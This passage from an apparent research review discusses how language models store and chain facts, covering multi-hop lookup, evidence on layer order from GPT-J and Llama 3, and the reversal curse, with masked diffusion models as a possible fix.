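Astra's accuracy falls with each added description. Repeated lookups would explain this more easily than a memory that makes the whole chain readable at once. Subramani suspects that looped layers explain Astra's lead. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* that OpenAI uses these layers in part of the model but has limited their use. Controlled experiments with looped networks make Subramani's explanation plausible, but Astra and Sol may differ in many other ways.

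*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on a lookup task with chains of up to ten hops, compared with 63% for GPT-5.5. This result is relevant to how the model stores facts only if the task drew on facts in the weights, which the post does not specify.

### Answers that appear before the middle steps

If a model looks up one fact after another, the bridge entities should appear in its internal vectors before the final answer does. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Layer-Order Inversion*, using GPT-J and Llama 3 8B and real questions of up to four hops. They copied a vector from the model into a different prompt and let the model continue the text to see which entity the vector represented.

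On two-hop questions, the bridge entity (the answer to the first hop) became readable before the final answer, as expected if the model looks up one fact and then the next. On four-hop questions that Llama 3 answered correctly, the final answer was readable at the end of the question from layer 4.2 on average, but the first bridge entity was readable at the subject's name only from layer 5.6. A strict chain of lookups cannot produce this order, because each lookup needs the result of the previous one.

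Either a global geometry or a shortcut could produce this result. The end of the question usually contains the last relation, so early layers may just retrieve common answers of the right kind. Liu and colleagues think that the early MLP layers retrieve many possible facts at once and that later attention layers select among them. This is still lookup, but it is broader and less orderly than retrieving the facts one after another.

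Shortcuts probably explain some of Llama 3's correct answers. When it knew all the single facts a question needed, it answered 59% of two-hop questions and 41% of four-hop questions. The much larger models in *ImplicitHop* answered at most 12% of four-hop questions, after Detkov and colleagues had removed chains with direct links. The two sets of questions differ in other ways too, but it would be surprising if Llama 3, with only 8 billion parameters, were so much better at combining facts.

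### Facts that work in only one direction

Models can struggle to use even a single fact when a question asks for it in reverse. Berglund and colleagues described this "reversal curse" in 2023. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) defines it more carefully, because reversing "A is B" to "B is A" does not always give a true statement. For example, "A dog is an animal" does not mean that an animal is a dog. A fair test also reverses the relation, so a model that has learned "Ada's tutor is Ben" should be able to answer "Whose tutor is Ben?"

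A lookup table explains why the network fails to retrieve a fact in reverse. The matrix stores the link between Ada and Ben as an outer product, and multiplying the matrix by Ada's key returns Ben. The matrix also contains the information needed to get from Ben to Ada, but the network never learned to retrieve it by multiplying from the other side. Without that ability, it needs a second entry for the reversed fact. ROME's edits also worked in only one direction.

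The simplest geometric memory scores a pair the same in both directions, so a geometric account has to explain where the network loses that symmetry. The network may have separate input and output embeddings, so that Ada's input vector can be close to Ben's output vector while Ben's input vector is far from Ada's output vector. Alternatively, the geometry may exist but the network has learned to use it only in the direction of its training examples. The path-star networks needed links in both directions to find paths, which is consistent with either explanation.

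Attribute superposition is inherently one-way. Ada's embedding includes a code for her tutor Ben, but Ben's embedding need not contain anything about Ada. The reversal curse is therefore evidence against a symmetric geometry, in which the network could recover a fact equally well from either entity, but not against storing facts in embeddings.

Masked diffusion models, which learn to fill in hidden words anywhere in a text instead of always predicting the next one, are less prone to the reversal curse. They sometimes have to recover Ada's name from a sentence that mentions Ben, so they get practice in both directions. The improvement could come from storing a second set of lookup entries or from reading the same geometry better. To distinguish the two, researchers could train a model on random facts in one direction and probe Ben's internal vector for Ada. If the probe worked on facts left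 out of its training, but the model still failed the reversed question, the problem would be in how the model reads the facts and not in how it stores them.
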